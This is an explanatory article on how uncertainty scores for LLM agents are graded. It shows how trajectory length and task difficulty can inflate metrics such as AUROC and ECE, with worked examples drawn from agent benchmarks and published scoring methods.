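# Trajectory length and task difficulty as confounds in agent uncertainty scores

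## What does an agent's uncertainty score measure, and how is it graded?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing a command, reading the result and issuing the next command, until it finishes or runs out of steps. Agents often fail, so whoever deploys one has to decide which results to accept and which runs to stop or pass to a person. An uncertainty score helps them decide. It either ranks runs by how likely they are to fail or estimates each run's probability of failure. A confidence score is the same number with the scale reversed, so that a high value means likely success.

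Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found almost no agent-focused papers from before 2024 in the literature they surveyed for *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and rapid growth since. Uncertainty scores for agents are hard to evaluate because agents fail more often on long runs and hard tasks. A score that only tracks length or difficulty will therefore do well on a test, even if it carries no information about the mistakes the agent is making on the current run.

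### One run, start to finish

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text game of household chores that agent researchers still use. In one sample walkthrough, the player must put a clean cloth in the bathtub. The player goes to a drawer, opens it, finds a candle and closes it. The player then finds a cloth on the countertop, takes it to the sink, cleans it, walks to the bathtub and puts it in, and the game prints "You won!" The player used nine commands and wasted three of them on the drawer.

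One complete execution like this is a trajectory, also called a run or an attempt, and each command with its reply is a step. The step index counts the steps so far and is known during the run, but the final length, nine here, is unknown until the run ends. Experimenters also set a step budget, the most steps a run may take. Lin and colleagues allowed 50 steps in ALFWorld, where the small open model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51% of its 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 32% of its 416. The outcome is binary, so an agent standing at the bathtub with a clean cloth when the budget runs out has failed, just like one that never found a cloth.

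*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) defines the target for a score partway through a run as P(Y = 1 | h), the probability that the whole run will succeed given the history so far, h. Y is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. This differs from the probability that the latest step was correct, which is hard to determine because many routes lead to the goal. For example, an agent can waste a move opening a drawer without affecting whether the run succeeds.

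*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an agent's uncertainty as the joint uncertainty of the entire trajectory, including the user's request and the replies from tools. When measured as entropy, this total is a sum with terms for every turn. The paper then requires the total to be lower, on average, for runs that earn a higher reward, so the score is still judged against the outcome.

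### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get an uncertainty score is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Its answer, in words or digits, is called verbalized confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed bug fix for which agents built on the same model estimated the probability of success at four points: 72% before any code was written, 78% midway, 92% from a reviewer of the finished patch, and 85% from a reviewer told to look for bugs. Across 100 software tasks, reviewers built on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate on average, but the true rate was 35%.

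What an uncertainty score measures depends on how the question is worded. Lin and colleagues asked their agents at every step for two confidence scores, one for the current action and one for the whole run. Multiplying the action scores along the run gives the prefix product, a common but rather crude way to turn step scores into a run score.

A second source is the model's own token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. A choice counts as uncertain if the chosen token had a low probability or if the probabilities were spread over many candidates (high entropy), and researchers usually average this uncertainty over the run. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes, but Oh and colleagues point out that most frontier models do not consistently expose them.

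Agreement between repeated runs can be measured without access to the model's internals. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 multi-step trivia questions. The scores included the share of runs that gave the most common answer and the number of different action sequences. Repeated runs are expensive, and an agent can fail the same way every time. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) reports moderate consistency even on tasks the agent never solved, and *GraphACM* (2026) found high consistency on some never-solved tasks. Agreement also yields only one value per task, so it cannot distinguish between attempts at the same task.

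Probes use the model's internal activations. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded these at the end of each action, averaged them over the run, compressed the result to 64 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to predict success. This requires open weights and a set of runs with known outcomes.

The last family of methods trains a predictor on features of the whole trajectory. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) compute 48 features, most of which summarize how token probabilities change within and across steps, and feed them to a logistic regression. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, also uses the number of steps. The paper describes such structural features as proxies for task complexity and agent efficiency.

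### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be graded on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks successful runs above failed ones. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed success rates. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the runs with a 70% forecast succeed.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name hides a simple count. Pair every success with every failure and ask how often the success has the higher confidence, with a tie worth one half:

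$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all success–failure pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0.5 means it is no better than chance, and below 0.5 means it is worse than chance.

For calibration, the standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the n forecasts into M bins by size, take the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it:

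$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{c}_m - \bar{y}_m\bigr|$$

The value depends on the choice of bins, and small bins push it upward, as Lin and colleagues warn. The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score mixes both qualities. It improves with calibration, and it also improves when the forecasts separate cases with different chances of success.

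For example, an agent might report confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on four runs, of which the first and third succeed. Only one of the four success–failure pairs is in the wrong order (the success at 0.6 and the failure at 0.8), so AUROC is 0.75. To calculate ECE, we can group the runs into two bins split at 0.5. The lower bin holds one failed run with a confidence of 0.3, a gap of 0.3. The upper bin holds three runs with a mean confidence of 0.77 and a success rate of 0.67, a gap of 0.1. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the runs gives an ECE of 0.15. The table adds two other sets of confidences for the same runs.

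| Forecasts for the four runs | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| The same, halved | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.244 |
| 0.5 for every run | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Halving every forecast doesn't change AUROC, because the order stays the same. The last row is more troubling, because its forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help predict which runs will fail. Half of the runs succeed, so a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but every pair is a tie. In general, if a fraction p of cases succeed (the base rate), a constant forecast of p has an ECE of zero, a Brier score of p(1 − p) and an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

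In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, the Llama agent's stated chance of success had an AUROC of 0.293, well below the chance level of 0.5, and an ECE of 0.650. The team then recalibrated it with isotonic regression, which can change the values of scores but cannot reverse their order. Because higher scores tended to go with failure, the recalibrated forecast was nearly constant. Its ECE fell below 0.001, but its AUROC was 0.498 and its Brier score was 0.098, the same as for a constant forecast at the base rate of 11%. On calibration alone, this uninformative forecast would have ranked first of the four estimators compared.

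That 11% also depends on the choice to count checkpoints instead of runs. A checkpoint is a point in a run at which someone records a forecast for later grading. Here every step was a checkpoint and was labeled with the outcome of its run. The same agent succeeded in 32% of its runs, but failed runs were longer and so contributed more steps. Similarly, about 20% of runs by Hathidara's untrained ALFWorld agent succeeded, but only about 6% of its steps belonged to a successful run. A constant forecast of 20% for that agent would be perfectly calibrated if graded by run and far too high if graded by step.

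### What a good AUROC can hide

Published AUROCs for agents vary widely. On a customer-service benchmark, Oh and colleagues got 0.47 to 0.66 from token probabilities and entropy, and 0.52 to 0.69 from verbalized confidence. On a common set of 100 questions, Mehta got 0.65 to 0.74 from agreement across repeated runs and 0.48 to 0.55 from verbalized confidence. In Mammen and colleagues' coding tasks, the activation probe reached 0.65 to 0.84, Holistic Trajectory Calibration 0.58 to 0.80, and token probability 0.45 to 0.70. *GraphACM* averages 0.81 across nine pairings of model and benchmark. The tasks differ, so these AUROCs can't be used to rank methods across papers. They also don't show what the better uncertainty scores are measuring.

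The length of a run or the difficulty of its task, L, can confound the uncertainty score. If L affects both the score c and the outcome Y, then c can predict Y even if the two are independent once L is known, a condition Lin and colleagues write as c ⊥ Y | L. Under this condition, someone who already knows L would learn nothing more about the outcome from the score.

Suppose nine of ten runs on easy tasks succeed and one of ten runs on hard tasks succeeds. A score gives every easy run 0.9 and every hard run 0.1. Of the 100 success–failure pairs, 81 are in the right order, 18 are ties and one is wrong, so AUROC is 0.90, higher than every figure in the list above. ECE is zero, and the Brier score is 0.09, against 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. All three results look excellent, but the score cannot distinguish successes from failures within either group, because it uses only task difficulty,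 which was known before the agent took its first step.

Researchers disagree about whether a predictor should use step count. Zhang and colleagues include it deliberately, but *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which estimates confidence from an agent's past experience, leaves it out because step counts predict failure "for spurious reasons". The choice depends largely on how the score will be used. A score that only detects task difficulty may be enough for choosing which tasks to give an agent, but not for deciding whether to stop a particular run. Length is also harder to interpret than difficulty, which is there before the run starts. An agent that has gone wrong often takes extra steps, so some of the extra length comes from the errors the score should catch.

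Hathidara separates three reasons why the confidence at a given step may rank correctly. The task may be easy. If the cloth is in plain view, a score that is high for every attempt at that chore will rank this attempt above most failures on harder chores, regardless of how it is going. Or the episode may be near its end. With the clean cloth in hand and the bathtub one move away, little can still go wrong, so it is easy to rank that step above the first step of a failed run. Position can also help in the opposite direction. Where failed runs continue until the step budget runs out, any score that simply falls with each step will rank well.

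The remaining reason is that the attempt is going well. To isolate it, one would compare a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, at the same step, and check whether the successful one had the higher confidence. Only this kind of correct ranking depends on how the run itself is going, and an AUROC pooled over all tasks and steps mixes it with the other two.

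## Why do longer runs fail more often, and is that still true on the same task?

Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, and task difficulty explains part of the gap. A bug that involves several files takes more reading and editing than a typo, and gives the agent more chances to get something wrong. Difficulty raises both the number of steps and the risk of failure, so run length and failure would be correlated even if extra steps did no harm.

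A failed run can also be long because the agent keeps working after it has gone wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For each run, annotators marked the decisive error that led to the failure and the point after which the agent never recovered. The median failed run had 27 steps. Half of the runs contained their decisive error by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12, though the annotators could judge this only in hindsight. Only 18% of runs ended soon after that point. In another 24%, the agent mostly tried to repair the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. In one run, the agent's command to enter a repository silently failed at step 2, and nearly all of the run came after that mistake. The agent built a whole website in the wrong directory and saw no error message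 until step 23.

Failed runs are also longer when an agent keeps trying until it reaches a step limit. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, sampled 40 runs from each of three coding agents. One of them, RepairAgent, keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches a limit of 40 iterations. Its successful runs averaged 22 iterations and its failed runs averaged 40, so practically every failure reached the limit. A limit of 80 would presumably make the failed runs longer and turn some of them into successes. AutoCodeRover, which writes a patch and stops without testing it, averaged only six iterations, with little difference between successes and failures.

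Other causes make failed runs shorter or successful runs longer. An agent that submits the first patch it writes will have short failed runs, and one that tests its patch carefully will have longer successful ones. Recovering from mistakes also adds steps, and 71% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined contained at least one error that the agent later overcame. So the size of the length gap, and even its sign, can depend on how an agent works and when it stops. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) makes a similar point about comparisons between agents, where a link between shorter runs and higher success rates could reflect forced early stopping, efficient search or a low step budget.

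### Across tasks, failures are longer for every agent

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared the successful and failed runs of three agents on SWE-bench. Each agent receives a real bug report from a public code repository and edits the code, and tests check whether the fix works. Across two subsets of the benchmark, Lite and Verified, failed runs were longer than successful ones in all six comparisons.

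| Agent and subset | Mean steps, successes | Mean steps, failures | Failures longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158 | 178 | 12.6% |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152 | 180 | 18.5% |
| OpenHands, Lite | 61 | 80 | 31.0% |
| Prometheus, Verified | 147 | 221 | 50.7% |
| Prometheus, Lite | 87 | 136 | 56.6% |
| OpenHands, Verified | 54 | 99 | 82.5% |

These step counts look high because the team counted each thought, action and result separately. The longest OpenHands runs, whether successful or failed, had 295 to 297 steps. That roughly fits the 100-iteration limit Bouzenia and Pradel report, so the limit probably explains some of the gap between OpenHands's successful and failed runs. Task difficulty probably contributes too, since the comparison puts an agent's successes on easy bugs next to its failures on hard ones.

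Separating difficulty from length requires many attempts at the same tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in *Beyond Resolution Rates*. Nearly every agent attempted every task once. Each agent paired a language model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and manages the loop.

They first made the usual comparison between each agent's failed and successful runs across all tasks. Failed runs were longer for every agent, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. The rank correlation between an agent's steps and a task's solve rate ranged from −0.13 to −0.57, so the link with difficulty was weak for some agents and fairly strong for others.

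### On the same task, the sign reverses

Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared agents that solved a task with agents that failed the same task. This requires mixed-outcome tasks, which have at least one success and one failure. Of the 500 tasks, 55 were solved by no agent and 29 by every agent, which left 416. On these, successful agents averaged 44.0 steps, about 11% more than the 39.6 for failed agents. Successes were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%, p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹).

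A trend that holds in pooled data and reverses within the groups is called Simpson's paradox. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task and ten at a hard one:

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 9 runs, mean 22 steps | 1 run, 20 steps |
| Hard task | 1 run, 66 steps | 9 runs, mean 60 steps |
| Both tasks pooled | 10 runs, mean 26.4 steps | 10 runs, mean 56 steps |

On each task, successful runs are 10% longer than failed ones. In the pooled data (bottom row), failed runs are more than twice as long as successful ones, because nine of the ten failures come from the hard task, where every run is long. A long run is therefore a sign of failure in the pooled data, but a mild sign of success for someone who already knows the task.

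The real reversal is harder to interpret than this example, in which a single agent makes all the attempts. Mehtiyev and Assunção first compared runs by the same agent on different tasks, then runs by different agents on the same task. The second comparison removes differences in task difficulty but, as they acknowledge, introduces differences between agents.

Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), and so did agents that spent more of the run testing (0.50). These habits differed widely between agents but hardly changed with the size of the fix a task required. SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately, whatever the task, and solved 15.1% of them. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet read code for nine or ten steps first and solved 70.4%. On a typical mixed-outcome task, the successes therefore probably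 come mostly from thorough agents with strong models, which use more steps for reading and testing, and the failures from hasty agents with weak models.

This alone could produce the reversal, even if every agent does worse on its own longer attempts. It would be another case of Simpson's paradox, with agents as the groups. For example, suppose a thorough agent and a hasty agent each attempt the same task ten times. The thorough agent succeeds eight times, and its successes average 60 steps and its failures 70. The hasty agent succeeds twice, and its successes average 20 steps and its failures 25. Each agent's failures are longer than its successes, but across both agents the successes average 52 steps and the failures 34, because eight of the ten successes come from the thorough agent and eight of the ten failures come from the hasty one.

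With a different pair of agents, the one with shorter runs can do better on the same tasks. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares SWE-agent, which averages 33 steps, with Agentless, a simpler system that averages 13. Agentless solved 63 tasks that SWE-agent failed, while SWE-agent solved 15 that Agentless failed. Step counts are also hard to compare across agents, because agents do different amounts of work per step. *DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark of installing research software, reports that Grok-4.20 issued 10.4 shell commands per task, which together contained 115.3 smaller commands. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro had the longest runs, at about 58 steps, and both did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which took 44.5.

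The reversal is good evidence that differences between tasks produce much of the usual length gap. It doesn't show that an agent would do better by taking more steps. It also doesn't show whether an attempt already longer than the agent's other attempts at the same task is likely to fail, because the data include only one run per agent and task.

### Repeated attempts by one agent

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all in the OpenHands framework, and measured length in tokens. They then ranked each model's four runs on each task from cheapest to most expensive.

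Token use is a fairly good stand-in for step count, since an agent usually rereads the whole history of the run at every step. If each step adds k tokens to that history, the agent reads roughly kn²/2 tokens over n steps, so token use grows faster than step count. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which follows a coding agent's software through 35 releases, reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between tokens and model turns. Failed tasks there took 1.8 times as many tool calls as solved ones (12.95 against 7.2) and 2.7 times as many tokens. The token ratio is somewhat less than 1.8 squared, or 3.2, as expected when part of each prompt has a fixed size.

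Across tasks, Bai and colleagues found the familiar pattern of lower accuracy on tasks that cost more. Among one model's four runs on the same task, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off, often peaking at an intermediate cost. The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file.

When the agent and the task are both fixed, neither shorter nor longer runs are consistently more successful. The attempts that use the fewest tokens are not the most likely to succeed, perhaps because they include runs where the agent stopped before checking its work. The attempts that use the most tokens gain nothing from the extra tokens, and their repeated edits suggest that some of the agents were no longer making progress. A score that only rises or only falls with length would therefore probably rank these attempts poorly.

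The experiment's four runs give only a coarse ranking, and the most expensive run typically cost only about twice as much as the cheapest, although the gap reached a factor of 30 in extreme cases. Token use also varies when nothing about the task changes. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports widely different token counts across ten repeats of the same prompt on the same code, and warns that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise. A result like longer successes on 63% of tasks is therefore meaningful only in aggregate.

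Other comparisons of token use and success control for fewer variables, and their results disagree more. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), where agents receive a series of requests about the same code, failed attempts produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as successful ones in the same round. *EvoCode-Bench* calls the direction of causation ambiguous, since code in a worse state may cause both the failure and the extra work. Bouzenia and Pradel found the opposite pattern for OpenHands, whose successful runs read more input tokens than its failed ones, but their sample had only about ten successes per agent. Across the 35 releases in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, token use and success rate were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02), even though failed tasks cost far more than solved ones.

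If failed runs always use up the step budget, as they may in ALFWorld, every failed attempt is at least as long as any successful one on the same task, so step index alone can separate failures from successes. A coding agent decides when to submit, so its failed runs can be short or long.

### Human time, pass rate and step count as measures of difficulty

Researchers who cannot compare attempts at the same task usually adjust for difficulty instead, and the result depends on how they measure difficulty. One measure is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. The evaluation nonprofit METR uses this to compute a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this length describes the task, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several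 times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original model as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\,\log_2 t$$

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are fitted separately for each AI model. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by β. The odds are even when log₂ t = α/β, so the 50% time horizon is 2 raised to the power α/β.

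On average, agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, but success rates can differ enormously between tasks of similar human length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A score that only separated these groups of tasks would rank the runs very well, even after an adjustment for human time.

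Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty over part of its range. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve, difficulty for the models barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so adjusting for human time within that range would do little to adjust for difficulty. The times are uncertain too. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. For the others it averaged only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%. In November 2026, METR added tasks with much longer estimated human times (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR regards measurements above 16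 hours on the earlier set of tasks as unreliable.

The observed pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, directly measures how difficult a task is for agents, and it can differ sharply from human estimates of difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção identified 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, although each required changing at most ten lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that four of them would take less than 15 minutes and the other eight 15 minutes to an hour. In one task, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution every time a user saved and reloaded it. The correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. The best agent understood the doubling but spent 61 steps trying to prevent it in four other files.

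A task's pass rate depends on which agents attempt it, and a few attempts give only a rough estimate. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail all four of its attempts 41% of the time (0.8⁴), which makes the task look impossible. If researchers compute the pass rate from the same runs they want to predict, the analysis is partly circular, because each run's outcome is part of its own difficulty measure. They can avoid this by using other agents' attempts or the same agent's other attempts.

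The agent's own step count or token use is the easiest measure to collect, but it correlates only loosely with the other two. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.32 (Kendall's τ) between human difficulty ratings and token use. About 7% of the tasks rated as taking under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated as taking over an hour. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews the evidence and likewise concludes that token use depends on the model, its framework and the programming language, and only weakly on expert-rated difficulty.

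Some models consistently use more tokens than others. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on average, and the ranking of models by token use was much the same on the 230 tasks they all solved and the 100 they all failed. Models also differ in how many extra tokens they use when they can't solve a task. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the tasks every model failed than on those every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more.

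Adjusting for step count is therefore risky. An agent's errors also add steps, so the adjustment would remove part of what an uncertainty score is supposed to detect.

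## How does length get into an uncertainty score?

Most uncertainty scores for a whole run are computed by scoring each step and then combining the step scores into one number. Several common ways of combining them give different results for a 5-step run and a 40-step run, even when every step is equally risky.

The clearest case is the prefix product. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.95 at every step out of habit. The product is 0.77 after 5 steps (0.95⁵) and 0.13 after 40 (0.95⁴⁰), although nothing has gone wrong in the 40-step run. The product ranks such runs exactly by step count, so it has the same AUROC as step count. A sum has the same problem, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. An uncertainty of 0.05 per step adds up to 0.25 after 5 steps and 2 after 40.

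Multiplying the per-step probabilities is correct when each step carries an independent chance of a fatal mistake. If that chance is 5%, a 40-step run has only a 13% chance of avoiding one. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability that a run is free of critical errors by multiplying the probability that the latest action is correct by the probability that the run was free of critical errors before it. That estimate can't rise as the run goes on. Agents often recover from mistakes, though, so the probability of an error-free run can be much lower than the probability of success.

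A maximum also grows with length. The expected maximum of T independent draws, uniform between 0 and 1, is T/(T + 1), or 0.83 for 5 steps and 0.98 for 40. Suppose that every success takes 5 steps, every failure takes 40, and each step's uncertainty is a random number drawn the same way. In any success–failure pair, the largest of the 45 numbers is equally likely to come from any step, so it comes from the failed run with probability 40/45. The maximum therefore has an AUROC of 0.89, even though the scores are random. The minimum confidence has the same problem, since the least confident step is the most uncertain one. Real step scores are usually correlated, which weakens the effect. If all steps in a run had the same score, the maximum would not depend on length.

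| Rule and step values | 5 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, 0.05 at every step | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Product, 0.95 at every step | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Maximum, random values | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Minimum, random values | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Mean of the highest fifth, random values | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Mean, random values | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Last step, random values | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Length also affects the mean in a way this table doesn't show, because the mean's spread shrinks as runs get longer. With random step values, about 6% of 5-step runs have a mean above 0.7, and practically no 40-step runs do. A filter that flags extreme scores will therefore pick mostly short runs. A single bad step also raises the mean less in a longer run, so the longer run looks safer after the same mistake. If one step scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the mean is 0.26 for a 5-step run and 0.12 for a 40-step run.

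Using only the last step's score avoids combining scores across steps, but which step comes last depends on how the run ended. A successful run may end with the action that completes the task, while a failed run may end wherever it hit the step limit.

### Averages with weights

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, use a weighted root mean square. For a run of N steps with uncertainties Uᵢ and weights Wᵢ, the score is

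$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_i U_i)^2}$$

Dividing by N stops the score from growing just because there are more terms, but the weights can still make it depend on length. One version of SAUP gives more weight to steps closer to the final answer. If the weight were simply the step index and every step had an uncertainty of 0.1, a 5-step run would score 0.33 and a 40-step run 2.35. Weights based on the fraction of the run completed would avoid most of this increase.

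The main version learns its weights. It measures how far the run's text has moved from the question and how far each observation is from the action that produced it. A hidden Markov model, trained on steps that people labeled, then classifies the agent as on track, somewhat off track or badly off track. A long run could score high because the agent has strayed, or because a long text tends to be further from a short question.

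On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts, weighting raised the AUROC for an agent built on Llama 3 8B from 0.584 to 0.668 with position weights and to 0.787 with learned ones. The team suggests that SAUP helps most on harder questions because they lead to longer runs, in which more uncertainty accumulates. But a score that only tracked length or difficulty might also do best on those questions. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the team compared SAUP with other uncertainty scores but not with step count.

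*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) deals with length explicitly. It splits the uncertainty at step t into an intrinsic part Iₜ, which reflects the range of decisions the agent might make given the history, and an extrinsic part Eₜ, which comes from earlier decisions. Eₜ has one term for each earlier step, so the number of extrinsic terms in a run grows roughly with the square of its length, from 10 in a 5-step run to 780 in a 40-step run. If every Iₜ is 1 and every extrinsic term is 0.5, the total uncertainty is 10 for the 5-step run and 430 for the 40-step run.

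The team calls this "Step Length Bias" and divides the total by the sum of 1 + Eₜ/Iₜ over the run. Some algebra shows what the division does:

$$\frac{\sum_t (I_t + E_t)}{\sum_t (1 + E_t/I_t)} = \frac{\sum_t w_t I_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = 1 + \frac{E_t}{I_t}$$

The result is a weighted average of the intrinsic uncertainties, and the extrinsic ones affect only the weights. Both runs in the example now score exactly 1, so having more terms no longer raises the score by itself. Length can still affect the score indirectly, through the weights. Duan and colleagues found that the extrinsic part makes up most of the uncertainty after the first few steps, so later steps tend to get larger weights. If late steps are usually more or less uncertain than early ones, long and short runs will still get different scores.

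On a benchmark of operating-system tasks, UProp's AUROC averaged 0.771 over five models, against 0.748 for the best baseline in the main comparison. The baselines averaged their step scores, so, like UProp, they did not automatically grow with the number of steps. This makes the comparison reasonably fair, but Duan and colleagues did not include step count as a baseline, and a normalized score can still correlate with length.

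### Maxima, minima and last steps

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, reject averaging because one bad episode can ruin a long conversation. They study customer-service dialogues in which both the agent and a simulated user act. The risk of a step is the largest of four signals: surprising words, repetition, a mismatch between a tool call and its result, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply. The score for a run of N steps combines the mean of the K highest step risks with the single highest:

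$$(1-w)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_{(i)} + w\,r_{(1)}, \qquad K = \max(1, \lfloor kN \rfloor)$$

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest step risk, k is a fixed fraction and w sets the balance between the two parts. With random step risks and k = 0.2, the first part rises from 0.83 at 5 steps to 0.89 at 40 and levels off at 0.90, because K grows with N. The second part keeps rising toward 1. With w = 0.5, the full score rises from 0.83 at 5 steps to 0.93 at 40. Using a fixed fraction of the steps therefore limits the effect of length, but a large w restores it. The values of k and w come from a search for those that best separate failed from successful dialogues. If the failed dialogues are longer, the search may select a large w only because it makes the score rise with length.

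TRACER also gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, whose main term is K times the mean of the K highest risks. With k = 0.2, K is 1 for a 5-step run and 8 for a 40-step run, so for the same mean, this term is eight times as large for the longer run. Under the bound's assumptions, extra steps can therefore add real risk, but the score leaves out the factor K.

Length affects the early-warning test too. Tayebati and colleagues measured how far into each failed dialogue the score first crossed a threshold. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, it did so within the first 20% of the dialogue in 97.3% of failures. But the first 20% is 8 steps of a 40-step run and 2 steps of a 10-step run, so random step risks would exceed 0.9 at least once by that point in 57% of the 40-step runs and 19% of the 10-step ones. The reported detection rates also cover only failed dialogues, so they don't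 measure how often successful ones would trigger a false alarm.

TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.673 to 0.809 across nine pairings of model and domain, higher than every baseline, including SAUP. The baselines again did not include step count.

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues compared the last step, the mean and the minimum as rules for scoring the same stated confidences. They ran 140 ALFWorld games and 140 tasks on WebShop, a simulated online store, with a limit of 50 steps. For a standard agent with no added checks, the AUROCs on ALFWorld were 0.913 for the last step, 0.783 for the mean and 0.667 for the minimum. The three rules ranked in the same order for all seven agent designs on both benchmarks.

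Random numbers could do about as well as the stated confidences did here, where the minimum over a run had an AUROC of 0.667. The standard agent averaged 16.2 steps on games that both it and the team's full system won, and 26.4 steps in failed runs. If every success took 16 steps and every failure 26, the minimum of independent random confidences would have an AUROC of 26/42, or 0.62. If every failure ran to the 50-step limit instead, it would be 50/66, or 0.76. Stated confidences are not independent random numbers, so this doesn't prove that length produced the 0.667, but it makes that result weak evidence that the least confident step marks a mistake.

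The minimum was better calibrated than the last step's value, with an ECE of 0.255 against 0.306. Part of that gain may be arithmetic, because the minimum can never exceed the last value or the mean, and any rule that lowers an overconfident agent's numbers tends to bring them closer to its success rate.

The 0.913 for the last step is impressive but hard to use during a run, because someone watching at step 12 can't tell whether it will be the last. In ALFWorld, the last step of a successful run completes the chore, so the agent has good reason to be confident by then. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues did not report how well run length alone would have done.

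### When the grader also depends on length

Researchers had earlier found the same problem in single answers, where length means the number of tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers usually look less certain. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed that some automatic graders are also biased by length, and that the two biases can reinforce each other.

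One such grader, ROUGE-L, measures the overlap between an answer and a reference. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model replies with a correct ten-word sentence containing that word. The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its ten words matches, so the combined ROUGE-L score is 0.18. A common cutoff is 0.5, so this correct answer would count as wrong. Because the long answer also has a low sequence probability, the evaluation would count the uncertainty score as having detected an error.

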